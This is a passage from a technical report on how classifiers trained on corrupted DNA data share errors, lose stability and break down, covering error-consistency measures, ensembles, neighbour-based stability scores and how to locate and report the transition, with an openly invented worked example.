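The match rate is how often two classifiers give the same wrong answer on the reads they both get wrong. By chance it is 1/(*K* − 1) for *K* classes, or 50% with three. Two classifiers that always answer Adeno have a match rate of 100%, because both label every COVID and SARS read as Adeno.

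| Two classifiers, three equally common classes | Accuracy of each | Agreement | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained, independent errors | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| Well trained, identical errors | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Both always answer Adeno | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| One always answers Adeno, the other COVID | 33% | 0% | 0% |

High accuracy indicates learning, and the match rate then shows whether the classifiers share their remaining errors. When accuracy is at chance, a match rate near 50% with low agreement suggests disorder, while high values of both suggest a shared failure. An exception is that two classifiers that separate the genomes perfectly but swap the names COVID and SARS have the same three scores as two that always answer Adeno. The mutual information between each classifier's answers and the true classes distinguishes the two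 pairs.

The match rate is imprecise when the classifiers are accurate, because they make few joint errors. With 6,000 validation reads, two independent classifiers at 80% accuracy are both wrong on about 240, which gives a standard error of three percentage points. With 600 reads, the standard error is ten points. The 50% baseline also needs adjusting if the errors are uneven. For the undamaged DNA classifiers, the baseline calculated from the confusion matrices is 53 to 57%, depending on the pair.

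### Error consistency

The match rate doesn't show how often two classifiers fail on the same examples. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

*P*(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Two classifiers that each misclassify 20% of cases are both wrong on 4% if their errors are independent, 12% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1.

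Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a related measure called error consistency. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong and apply Cohen's kappa to those records:

error consistency = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp), where *c*_exp = *A*₁*A*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂).

Here *c*_obs is the share of examples on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors are independent. When the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals ρ.

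Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with sixteen image networks on altered pictures, such as line drawings. The networks made errors on the same pictures as one another more consistently than people did. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers concluded that networks and people were probably using very different strategies. High consistency would not have shown that they used the same strategy, since different strategies can produce the same errors.

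A difference in accuracy between two classifiers limits how high their error consistency can be. Suppose one is 80% accurate and the other has fallen to 33%. They can both be right on at most 33% of the examples and both wrong on at most 20%, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.22. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency between people and networks to such a difference in accuracy. In a degradation experiment, error consistency could fall simply because one classifier broke down at a slightly lower corruption level than the other.

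Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the score is also noisy. They estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many new samples drawn from the original examples, with repeats allowed. In simulations where the true score was 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples. They found that many published differences between image networks were not statistically significant. They also interpreted the score as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate classifiers, an error consistency of 0.5 would result if the second half of the time copied whether the first was right or wrong, and was otherwise independent.

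### Counting different mistakes as disagreement

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a classifier gives. Suppose two classifiers identify every Adeno read correctly but always choose different wrong answers for the COVID and SARS reads. Their error consistency is 1, although they never make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as error consistency but uses the probabilities that each classifier gives to the possible answers:

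*c*_obs = average over examples of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*),

*c*_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1).

The sum runs over the *n* possible answers *o* to an example, and *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the classifiers give to the right answer. If a classifier reports only its answer, that answer gets a probability of 1, and *c*_exp becomes the expected agreement calculated earlier. The two classifiers that never make the same mistake then score 0, and two that always answer Adeno score 1. In the nearly undamaged run, the pairs of DNA classifiers score 0.32 (network and tree), 0.38 (tree and forest) and 0.44 (network and forest).

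Calculating CAPA from probabilities can hide a shared breakdown. Near the zero point, a classifier might give every read a 34% probability of being Adeno and 33% for each of the other two classes. Two such classifiers make identical decisions on all reads, yet their CAPA is almost zero because the probabilities are so close to even. It is 1 when calculated from the decisions alone, so an experimenter should report both versions.

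### Correlated errors in language models

The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the match rate on two public collections of multiple-choice answers. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and compared these ratings with human ratings.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Match rate if wrong answers were random | Average match rate |
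|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often than the random baseline in every pair from the Hugging Face collection and in 97.5% of pairs from HELM. One HELM pair, from different companies with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. On Hugging Face, this match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic design. More accurate models also had higher match rates, even after allowing for company and design.

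*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared errors matter when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used a judging model's own answers as the answer key, so the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without a key, whether written answers were right. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by CAPA, and this relation remained significant for every judge after controlling for the judged model's accuracy.

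Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, using signals read from the models' internal states. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly. Lower correlation helps little if the second model makes more errors, as the formula for joint errors implies.

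### Are the shared errors just hard examples?

Classifiers may err on the same examples because some examples are hard for any classifier. Suppose two classifiers are always right on half of the examples and 60% accurate on the other half, where their errors are independent. Each has 80% accuracy overall, but they agree on 72% of the examples and have an error consistency of 0.25. If their errors were independent across all examples, these figures would be 66% and 0. The match rate stays at 50%, because difficulty alone doesn't favour one wrong answer. Some examples also have a particularly tempting wrong answer, which raises the match rate as well.

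*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both of Kim and colleagues' collections with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation between the language models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That result isn't conclusive, because they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 57 classifiers, 40 of them random forests, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. There seemed to be no excess correlation when they analysed the forests alone, but it appeared once they added other types of classifier and 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can explain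 away any pattern of shared errors.

Difficulty should therefore be estimated from classifiers outside the pair being compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this by calculating a baseline for wrong-answer agreement on each question from models outside the pair. The baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but not for a mistake that all the models share.

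A degradation experiment allows a better control, because the experimenter can train reference classifiers on clean data. If those classifiers get an example right and the ones trained on damaged data all get it wrong in the same way, the example isn't hard in itself. The Bayes classifier trained on undamaged reads mistook only 58 of the 2,000 COVID reads for Adeno. If it calls nearly all of them Adeno after breaking down on damaged training data, the difficulty of the reads can't be the main reason.

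At moderate corruption levels, this control isn't enough, since a borderline read may be easy after clean training but hard after any weaker training. The experimenter can then make two copies of the training data, damaged independently at the same level. If classifiers trained on the same copy share more errors than classifiers trained on different copies, the specific damage in that copy is partly responsible. If both groups share equally many errors, the cause is either the difficulty of the reads or an effect common to all such damage, such as the reversed base frequencies that favour Adeno. The clean reference classifiers help to distinguish these two causes.

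### Estimating error from disagreement

Some researchers use disagreement between classifiers to estimate accuracy when the test examples are unlabeled. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, observed that when two classifiers of the same type learn from separate training sets, the probability that they agree is often close to their accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when the classifiers shared one training set. They trained image networks on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights between runs. Pairs of networks disagreed on 30.7% of the test images, close to the networks' average error of 33.7%.

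Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two training runs equals the error rate, on average, if the collection of runs is calibrated. In a calibrated collection, when a share *q* of the runs choose a class, that class is right for a share *q* of such examples. With two classes, take the examples for which a share *q* of the runs answer A. Two random runs disagree on these with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Calibration implies that a share *q* of these examples are truly A, and a random run is wrong on those with probability 1 − *q*. On the rest, it is wrong with probability *q*. The total error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*), which equals the disagreement rate.

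In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when a reliable estimate matters most. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels, but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

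Shared damage to the training data breaks that assumption. If every run labels every read Adeno, the runs never disagree, so the estimated error is zero. But only a third of the reads are Adeno, so the true error is 67% and the collection of runs is badly calibrated.

Disagreement can also overstate the error. Suppose two networks have memorised 40% uniform label noise over ten classes, so that each is wrong on 40% of clean examples, as in the 2019 account by Chen and colleagues. If they err independently, they disagree on 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²/9) = 62% of the examples. That equals their error rate on new examples with equally noisy labels, because the networks are calibrated to the noisy labels instead of the true ones.

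Even without any assumption about calibration, the disagreement rate between two classifiers gives a minimum for their average error, but no corresponding maximum. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half the disagreement rate.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The same idea could work for DNA reads if the experimenter knows only that two reads come from different genomes. If two classifiers each assign both reads to Adeno, they must share at least one mistake. The method misses consistent errors, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so finding no contradictions doesn't show that the classifiers are right.

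### Does combining classifiers help?

Researchers often combine several classifiers into an ensemble, for instance by majority vote. Karr and Ruane suggest that this may not help on either side of the breakdown at 75% corruption. Below that level, the classifiers may already be mostly right, and above it they have all failed in the same way.

If all the classifiers answer Adeno, a vote among them will also give Adeno. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states that if the members of an ensemble are all wrong on the same share β of the examples, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. β is 0.2³ = 0.8% for three independent classifiers with 80% accuracy, and 67% for three that always answer Adeno. The experimenter should count the examples that every classifier gets wrong, because estimates of β based on the correlation between pairs of models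 were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in that study's open-ended tests.

Combining classifiers can improve accuracy considerably if their errors are independent. A majority vote of three such classifiers, each 80% accurate, would be right about 90% of the time. According to *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), Hansen and Salamon proved in 1990 that if each classifier is wrong less than half the time on an example and their errors are independent, the ensemble's error on that example can approach zero as more classifiers are added. The review adds that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

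Karr and Ruane's agreement counts limit how much their classifiers could gain from a majority vote. In the nearly undamaged run, the network, the tree and the forest all agreed on 4,032 of the 6,000 reads, exactly two agreed on 1,877, and all three differed on 91. The network and the tree outvoted the forest on only 331 reads, so if the vote follows the forest when all three differ, its accuracy can be at most 5.5 percentage points above or below the forest's 86%.

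The classifiers' accuracies limit the possible gain further. On undamaged data, the three classifiers gave 14,181 right answers in total. With that total, the vote would be right most often if the matching pair were right on every read where exactly two classifiers agreed. Even then, only about 90% of its answers would be right. A vote among these three could therefore beat the forest by at most about four percentage points, and could also do worse.

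But the forest is an ensemble of decision trees, and it scored 86% on the clean validation reads while the single tree scored 74%. The comparison is inexact because Karr and Ruane pruned the single tree and the forest builds its trees differently, but it suggests that combining classifiers can help considerably when the training data are good. The forest is designed to make its trees differ, whereas the network and the single tree are weaker classifiers than the forest and share many of its errors.

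*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) uses the ratio of the disagreement rate to the average error rate. With three classes, its theorem guarantees that a vote improves on the average member if this ratio is at least 1.25. Pairs of the three DNA classifiers disagree on 22% of the reads, and the average error is 21%, so the ratio is about 1.05. This is too low for the guarantee, though a vote may still help.

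A vote among language models can be much less accurate than its best member. In the Colombian law benchmark, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this doesn't justify the conclusion in the benchmark's analysis that the models collectively know the answer. If the questions have four options, 15 independent random guessers would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of them.

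Karr and Ruane's two cases also leave out training data that are very noisy but still informative, and combining classifiers may help most with such data. In *Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise*, Nikolaidis, Plagemann and colleagues (2020) trained each network on part of the data and stopped before it could fit the wrong labels in detail. They then used the networks' combined answers as new labels for a final network. Accuracy in recognising digits improved by 6.7% to 49.3%, and kappa for detecting sleep apnoea improved by 0.02 to 0.55. Networks trained on different subsets memorise different errors, which partly cancel out when the answers are combined.

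This advantage ends at the zero point, where the training data contain nothing for a combination of classifiers to recover. Beyond that point, a vote among classifiers whose errors differ can do harm because it reproduces the reversed relation more reliably, as a vote among many neighbours does.

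## Testing how a decision holds up under small changes to the input

A stability test compares a classifier's answers to nearly identical inputs. If changing a single letter of a DNA read changes the decision, the evidence for that decision was probably weak. The test needs no labels and no second classifier. Its weakness is that a classifier can pass perfectly by giving every input the same answer.

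### Changing one base at a time

In the May 2026 revision of their study of classifier boundaries, Karr and colleagues define two reads as neighbours if they differ at exactly one position. Each of a read's 101 positions holds one of five symbols: the four bases, or N for a base the sequencer couldn't identify. A read therefore has 101 × 4 = 404 neighbours. The experimenter runs the classifier on the read and all its neighbours, then counts how many neighbours get a different answer from the read. One wrong base doesn't change which genome a read came from, so if a read and its neighbour get different answers, at least one is wrong.

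A read's Boundary Status is the number of other classes that the classifier assigns to the read's neighbours. With three genomes, it can be 0, 1 or 2. A read with a status of 1 or 2 lies on the classifier's boundary. The status doesn't measure how many neighbours are classified differently from the read, so a read with one such neighbour can have the same status as a read with 200.

Neighbor Similarity takes the number into account. It is 1 minus the Hellinger distance between two distributions, one with all its weight on the read's own decision and the other showing how the neighbours' decisions are spread over the classes. Let *f* be the share of neighbours with the same decision as the read. The other classes together contribute 1 − *f* to the sum in the Hellinger formula, however the dissenting neighbours divide among them. The squared distance is then ½[(1 − √*f*)² + (1 − *f*)] = 1 −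 √*f*, which gives

NS = 1 − √(1 − √*f*).

| Neighbours with the same decision | *f* | Neighbor Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All 404 | 1 | 1 |
| 403 | 0.998 | 0.965 |
| About 364 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 202 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The score changes fastest near the top of the scale. A single differing neighbour lowers it by 0.035, and a score of 0.77 means that only a tenth of the neighbours differ. The last row shows the least stable read that Karr and colleagues found.

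### Stability on undamaged data

For the Bayes classifier trained on undamaged data, 1,791 of the 5,869 training reads (30.5%) have at least one neighbour with a different decision. The classifier makes far more errors on these reads than on the others.

| Boundary Status | Reads | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,078 | 382 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,601 | 598 | 37% |
| 2 | 190 | 101 | 53% |

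The classifier mislabels 39% of all reads on the boundary. SARS reads, which it gets wrong most often, are also the most likely to lie there (40%, against 30% for Adeno and 22% for COVID). But 382 of the 1,081 errors, more than a third, are on reads whose neighbours all get the same label as the read itself, so even a well-trained classifier makes many mistakes that persist under small changes to the input.

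The Bayes classifier also reports a confidence, the probability it gives to the genome it chooses. Neighbor Similarity has a correlation of 0.85 with this confidence, and accepting only reads above a cut-off works about equally well with either measure. Changing one base affects at most three of the factors the classifier multiplies, so it can usually change the choice only when the leading genomes have similar probabilities, which is also when confidence is low.

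Neighbor Similarity therefore adds little for this classifier. Karr and colleagues intend it mainly for classifiers that lack a principled confidence measure, such as decision trees, but their breakdown of errors covers only the Bayes classifier. The score also can't rank the 4,078 reads that all score exactly 1.

They did compare the size of the boundary for all four classifiers, using the undamaged training reads.

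| Classifier | Reads on the boundary | Average Neighbor Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 31% | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 37% | 0.902 |
| Decision tree | 76% | 0.839 |
| Random forest | 37% | 0.990 |

The forest's average must be wrong. A read on the boundary can score at most 0.965, so with 37% of the reads there, the average can't exceed 0.987.

### Stable but wrong

A classifier that assigns every possible read to Adeno has learned nothing, but its Neighbor Similarity is 1 for every read, higher than any average in the table.

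Karr and Ruane came close to this case when they changed the bases in the training reads. For the Bayes classifier, the network and the forest, the share of validation reads with no dissenting neighbour was fairly steady up to about 75% corruption, fell sharply there, then rose again as the classifiers settled on Adeno. The Bayes classifier's Neighbor Similarity was also high at low corruption levels and at the highest ones. Near 75%, the network's scores dipped less than the Bayes classifier's, and the forest's dipped more. Someone who looked only at these scores could easily mistake a broken classifier for a good one.

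The dip probably occurs because, near 75%, the remaining differences between classes are mostly sampling error. For many reads, no class then has a clear lead, so changing one base can change the decision. At higher levels, the reversed base frequencies give Adeno a consistent lead.

For the decision tree, by contrast, more than 70% of the validation reads were on the boundary at every corruption level, even after the breakdown, when the tree assigned almost all of them to Adeno. Stability therefore doesn't always recover when a classifier falls back on a default prediction. The tree's Neighbor Similarity scores also formed three separate peaks, which persisted as corruption increased but moved towards lower values. Karr and Ruane write that they can't suggest a reason for this.

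The peaks may arise because a tree compares the frequencies of individual triplets with fixed cut-offs, and most triplets occur in a read only a few times or not at all. A triplet that occurs once disappears with any of 12 single-base changes, four at each of its three positions. If only those changes alter the decision, the score is 0.88. If losing either of two such triplets would change the decision, the score is about 0.83. Scores could therefore bunch around a few values, and many reads would be on the boundary. Checking which base changes alter the tree's decisions would test this.

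Irrelevant training data produced the most misleading results. As Karr and Ruane added irrelevant reads, the boundary rapidly shrank to almost nothing for the network, the tree and the forest. Once the forest classified nearly every read as *P. gingivalis*, its decisions were almost perfectly stable even though nearly all of them were wrong. Karr and Ruane warn that people may get a "false sense of security" if they use Neighbor Similarity to measure confidence.

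Unfamiliar inputs can have the same effect without any damage to the training data. Karr and colleagues ran the undamaged Bayes classifier on sequences from other sources.

| Source of the sequences | Assigned to Adeno | No dissenting neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation reads | 32% | 69% |
| Random sequences | 91% | 79% |
| *E. coli* | 93% | 88% |
| *P. gingivalis* | 86% | 76% |
| Human chromosome 1 | 46% | 55% |
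| Norovirus, HPV and H5N1 | 47% | 48% |

Only the validation reads come from the three genomes the classifier was trained on, so every answer in the other rows is wrong. Yet decisions for the random and bacterial sequences are more stable than those for the validation reads. Karr and colleagues suggest using Boundary Status to detect data that differ from the training data. That idea has limits, because decisions for the human and viral sequences are less stable than those for the validation reads. Unusually high or low stability is a reason to look at the data, but normal stability doesn't show that the data resemble the training data.

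### Reading stability beside accuracy

In a degradation experiment, Neighbor Similarity is useful when its distribution is compared across corruption levels, on the same validation reads and always alongside accuracy. If stability dips where accuracy falls, many decisions have become nearly tied between classes. If stability then recovers while accuracy stays at chance, the classifier is probably defaulting to one class, and counting the reads assigned to each class will confirm this.

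This comparison needs the distribution of scores as well as the average. The Bayes classifier averages 0.929 because about 70% of reads score 1 and the rest average 0.77. If every read had exactly four neighbours classified differently from it, the average would be almost the same, but Boundary Status could not separate safer decisions from riskier ones.

The experimenter should also calculate accuracy separately for reads on and off the boundary at each level of damage. For the Bayes classifier on undamaged data, accuracy is 61% on the boundary and 91% off it. A classifier that assigns every read to Adeno has 33% accuracy on its stable reads. Once accuracy on stable reads falls to chance, even high stability is no longer evidence that the answers are correct.

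A low score could come from an ambiguous read, a poor classifier or bad training data. Karr and colleagues suggest that a wide range of scores points to the individual reads, while uniformly low scores point to the classifier or its training data, unless the task is simply hard. If a read is on the decision boundary of several classifiers, the read is more likely to be the problem. A degradation experiment makes the cause easier to identify because the validation reads never change. If a read's score changes more between corruption levels than between repeated runs at one level, the damage to the training data is responsible.

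Testing only changes to the input could miss changes that damaged labels cause inside a network. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, trained image networks with increasing shares of random labels and measured how much noise it took to make a network give its original answer no more than half the time. When they added the noise to the network's internal signals, the amount needed fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, but when they added it to the input images, the amount showed no consistent trend.

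### The cost of checking neighbours

Checking every neighbour of 6,000 validation reads takes about 2.4 million classifications, and doing so for four classifiers at 14 corruption levels takes about 136 million. The work is easy to divide among computers because each neighbour can be classified independently. An experimenter who only wants to know whether a read is on the boundary can stop at the first neighbour that is classified differently from the read. Longer sequences have more neighbours. A sequence of 10,000 bases has about 40,000, which may be too many for a slow classifier such as SeqScreen, a program that identifies DNA from dangerous organisms.

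Sampling the neighbours reduces the computation. Karr and colleagues put each read's neighbours in random order, calculated Neighbor Similarity from the first few, and fitted a linear model to predict the full score from these partial ones. With 20 neighbours, the typical error was 5% of the average score, and using more than 80 improved it little. Using 20 would cut the 136 million classifications to under 7 million, plus those needed to calculate full scores for enough reads to fit the model.

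A sample of 20 neighbours is much less reliable for Boundary Status. If 40 of a read's 404 neighbours differ, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 5% if only one neighbour differs. An error of 5% is also about 0.05 on the Neighbor Similarity scale, which is more than the 0.035 difference between a read with one differing neighbour and a read with none. Sampling is therefore better for comparing whole distributions than for deciding whether a particular read is on the boundary.

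### Neighbours for images and text

A useful neighbour differs from the original input by a small change that leaves the right answer the same. Single-base changes meet this requirement and also occur in nature, but other kinds of data have no equally obvious equivalent. For images, Karr and colleagues consider changing one pixel by one colour level. Each pixel has three colour values that can go up or down, so a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has up to 6.3 million such neighbours. The team considers a full analysis on that scale impossible, and changes that small would rarely matter anyway.

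Mild changes to the whole image are more practical. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Its label stability score is the share of the six that leave the network's decision unchanged. This score resembles *f* in the formula for Neighbor Similarity, but it uses six chosen changes instead of all 404 possible ones.

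Label stability was worse than the network's confidence, measured as its highest class probability, at separating right decisions from wrong ones. On undamaged images, label stability had an average AUC of 0.70 for one group of networks, compared with 0.88 for confidence. Adding a measure of how much the confidence changed raised the AUC only to 0.82, and the procedure took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Kalita and Singh proved that a change can flip a decision only if the leading class's margin is small relative to the shift in the network's scores, and the network's ordinary output already contains that margin. Their scores did add information when noise or a deliberate attack had made the network overconfident.

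They also produced stable mistakes by training the network on CIFAR-10 with most of the bird and cat pictures removed, then testing it on equal numbers of all ten classes.

| Bird and cat pictures kept | Accuracy on all classes | Birds and cats recognised | Label stability for birds and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 77% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 82% | 48% | 0.81 |
| 2% | 75% | 9% | 0.82 |

The network went from recognising most birds and cats to missing nearly all of them, while its stability on those pictures hardly changed.

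With text, changing one word can reverse the right answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a review. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) instead rewords a whole problem without changing its meaning and checks whether a language model gives the same answer. It counts missing answers as disagreement, because otherwise a model that repeatedly failed to answer would look consistent.

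## Locating the transition and reporting it

Karr and Ruane report that their DNA classifiers break down at 75% corruption but give no margin of error. A useful one would be hard to calculate from only two runs of the main experiment, with corruption levels five percentage points apart. A better estimate needs more levels near the drop, more repetitions, and a decision beforehand about which feature of the curve counts as the transition.

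### Running the levels

After a coarse first pass, the experimenter has two candidate locations for the transition, the level where accuracy dropped and the level where the calculated signal factor λ reaches zero. The fine levels should cover both and continue a few points beyond the higher one to show whether accuracy levels off, recovers or falls below chance. For the DNA experiment, levels from 66% to 82% in steps of two percentage points would be enough.

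Each repetition needs newly corrupted data and a new training seed. Retraining on a single corrupted copy shows only how much scores vary because of training, and that copy may be unusual. To separate the two sources of variation, the experimenter can make several copies at the same corruption level and train several times on each. If scores from one copy vary as much as scores from different copies, most of the variation comes from training.

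### From raw accuracies to a midpoint

The figures in this example are invented. A classifier sorts 1,000 clean validation examples into four equally common classes. The experimenter changes a share *p* of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong class, so λ = 1 − 4*p*/3 and the zero point is *p* = 75%. Each of the five runs covers every corruption level, with its own corrupted labels and training seed.

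| Wrong labels | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 96% |
| 20% | 95 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 95% |
| 40% | 93 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 93% |
| 60% | 86 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 87 | 86% |
| 64% | 79 | 82 | 77 | 76 | 81 | 79% |
| 68% | 66 | 71 | 62 | 63 | 68 | 66% |
| 70% | 55 | 62 | 51 | 50 | 62 | 56% |
| 72% | 43 | 49 | 38 | 39 | 46 | 43% |
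| 74% | 30 | 33 | 27 | 31 | 29 | 30% |
| 76% | 22 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 20% |
| 80% | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8% |

The midpoint here is the level at which kappa, the chance-corrected score, has fallen to half its clean value. With four equal classes, kappa is (*A* − 25%)/75%, so this happens when accuracy is halfway between its clean value and 25%. For run 1, that is (96 + 25)/2 = 60.5%. Accuracy was 66% at the 68% level and 55% at the 70% level, so a straight line between them gives

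midpoint = 68 + 2 × (66 − 60.5)/(66 − 55) = 69.0%.

The same calculation gives 70.2, 68.2, 68.5 and 70.2% for the other runs. The mean is 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.96 points, so the standard error is 0.96/√5 = 0.43. For five runs, the 95% interval is the mean ± 2.78 standard errors, or 68.0 to 70.4%. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points would take about 17 runs.

The transition's width can also be measured, as the distance between the degradation levels at which kappa has fallen to three-quarters and to one-quarter of its clean value. It averages 7.8 points here, with an interval of 7.4 to 8.3. Calculating the width for each run and then averaging is better than averaging the curves first, which would combine runs that drop at different levels into one gentler slope.

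The interval must come from the variation between whole runs. If the corruption is nested, the levels within a run share many wrong labels, so treating the 55 accuracies as independent would make the interval too narrow. The runs also share a validation set, whose sampling error doesn't show up as variation between them. With 1,000 examples, that error is about 1.5 points of accuracy near the midpoint. Accuracy there falls by about 5 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels, so the error could shift the midpoint by about 0.3 percentage points.

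### Three points on one curve

A user can't tell from the midpoint alone when the damage begins or when learning ends. In the invented data, these three points are far apart.

| Point | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first falls materially, here by 5 points | 46% | Somewhere between 40 and 60% |
| Accuracy falls fastest | 72% | 68 to 76% in individual runs |
| Kappa reaches zero | 75.0% | 74.7 to 75.3% |

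The first point depends on what counts as material, which the experimenter should decide before seeing the results, based on how the classifier will be used. The five runs give a 95% interval of 43 to 49%, but this assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line across a gap where no levels were tested. Accuracy could instead stay flat until 55% and then fall. Extra runs at 45, 50 and 55% would show which happens.

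The steepest point is the least stable marker of the transition. Between 70% and 74% wrong labels, average accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each additional percentage point. In a single run, however, the steepest step can be anywhere from 68–70% to 74–76%, because subtracting neighbouring accuracies magnifies their random errors. The steepest point comes after the midpoint because accuracy keeps falling after it reaches chance.

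For the third point, the experimenter has to distinguish a score that crosses zero from one that settles there. In this example, kappa is 0.07 at the 74% level and −0.07 at 76%. Both intervals exclude zero, so the crossing can be placed between those two levels. If the classifier fell back on a default prediction instead, kappa would stay at zero, and the experimenter would report the first level at which the interval for kappa includes zero. A smaller experiment has a wider interval, so learning would seem to end earlier. The report should therefore give the interval for kappa as well as the level.

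All three points belong in the report. Karr and Ruane report only the steep drop near 75%, although accuracy began falling at the lowest corruption levels. A reader who knew only that figure might conclude that training data with half the bases changed were still safe to use.

### Choosing a curve to fit

The only assumption in the midpoint calculation was that the curve is straight between neighbouring levels. A fitted model uses all the levels at once, which helps when the data are noisy, but each common model can be misleading in a different way.

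An S-curve has the form

*A*(*p*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*)/(1 + e^((*p* − *m*)/*s*)),

where *U* is the accuracy at the top, *L* is the floor, *m* is the midpoint and *s* sets the width. If *U* and *L* are known, ln((*A* − *L*)/(*U* − *A*)) falls in a straight line as *p* rises, so ordinary regression can find *m* and *s*. For the invented averages from 60 to 80%, with *U* = 96% and *L* = 0, it gives *m* = 70.5%.

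Many experimenters would set *L* to chance instead. With *L* = 25%, the curve can't be fitted to the levels where accuracy is below chance, and the levels from 60 to 74% give *m* = 67.6%, which is outside the interval of 68.0 to 70.4% calculated directly for the same midpoint. The S-curve is symmetrical, whereas these accuracies decline slowly at first and then quickly. The regression also weights the level nearest the floor heavily. Plotting the fitted curve over the raw data would reveal the problem.

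Broken-line regression fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown level of wrong labels. In the invented data, the lines meet at 62.8%. For each extra percentage point of wrong labels, accuracy falls by 0.16 points before the bend and 4.8 after it. The bend is a reasonable estimate of where the steep part begins, but a poor estimate of the midpoint. The method also fits a bend to a smooth curve that has none, and it needs a third line if accuracy levels off again.

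A change-point test finds the split that best divides the levels into two groups, each with its own constant accuracy. Here the best split is between 68 and 70%, and a split between 70 and 72% fits almost as well. The test suits a curve that is flat, drops once and stays flat. But it compares that step only with no change at all, so a significant result is not evidence of a sudden drop. A steady decline in accuracy from 90 to 40% would also produce a significant "change point" near the middle.

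None of these models matches the curves in the DNA experiment, where accuracy declined in a straight line, dropped and then stayed low. A sloping line with a jump would describe them better, but with levels five points apart, the jump would fit equally well anywhere between two neighbouring levels. If individual runs near the drop either succeed or fail outright, it makes more sense to fit an S-curve to the share of runs that failed. The curve's midpoint is the level at which half the runs fail.

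### Checking whether a cliff is real

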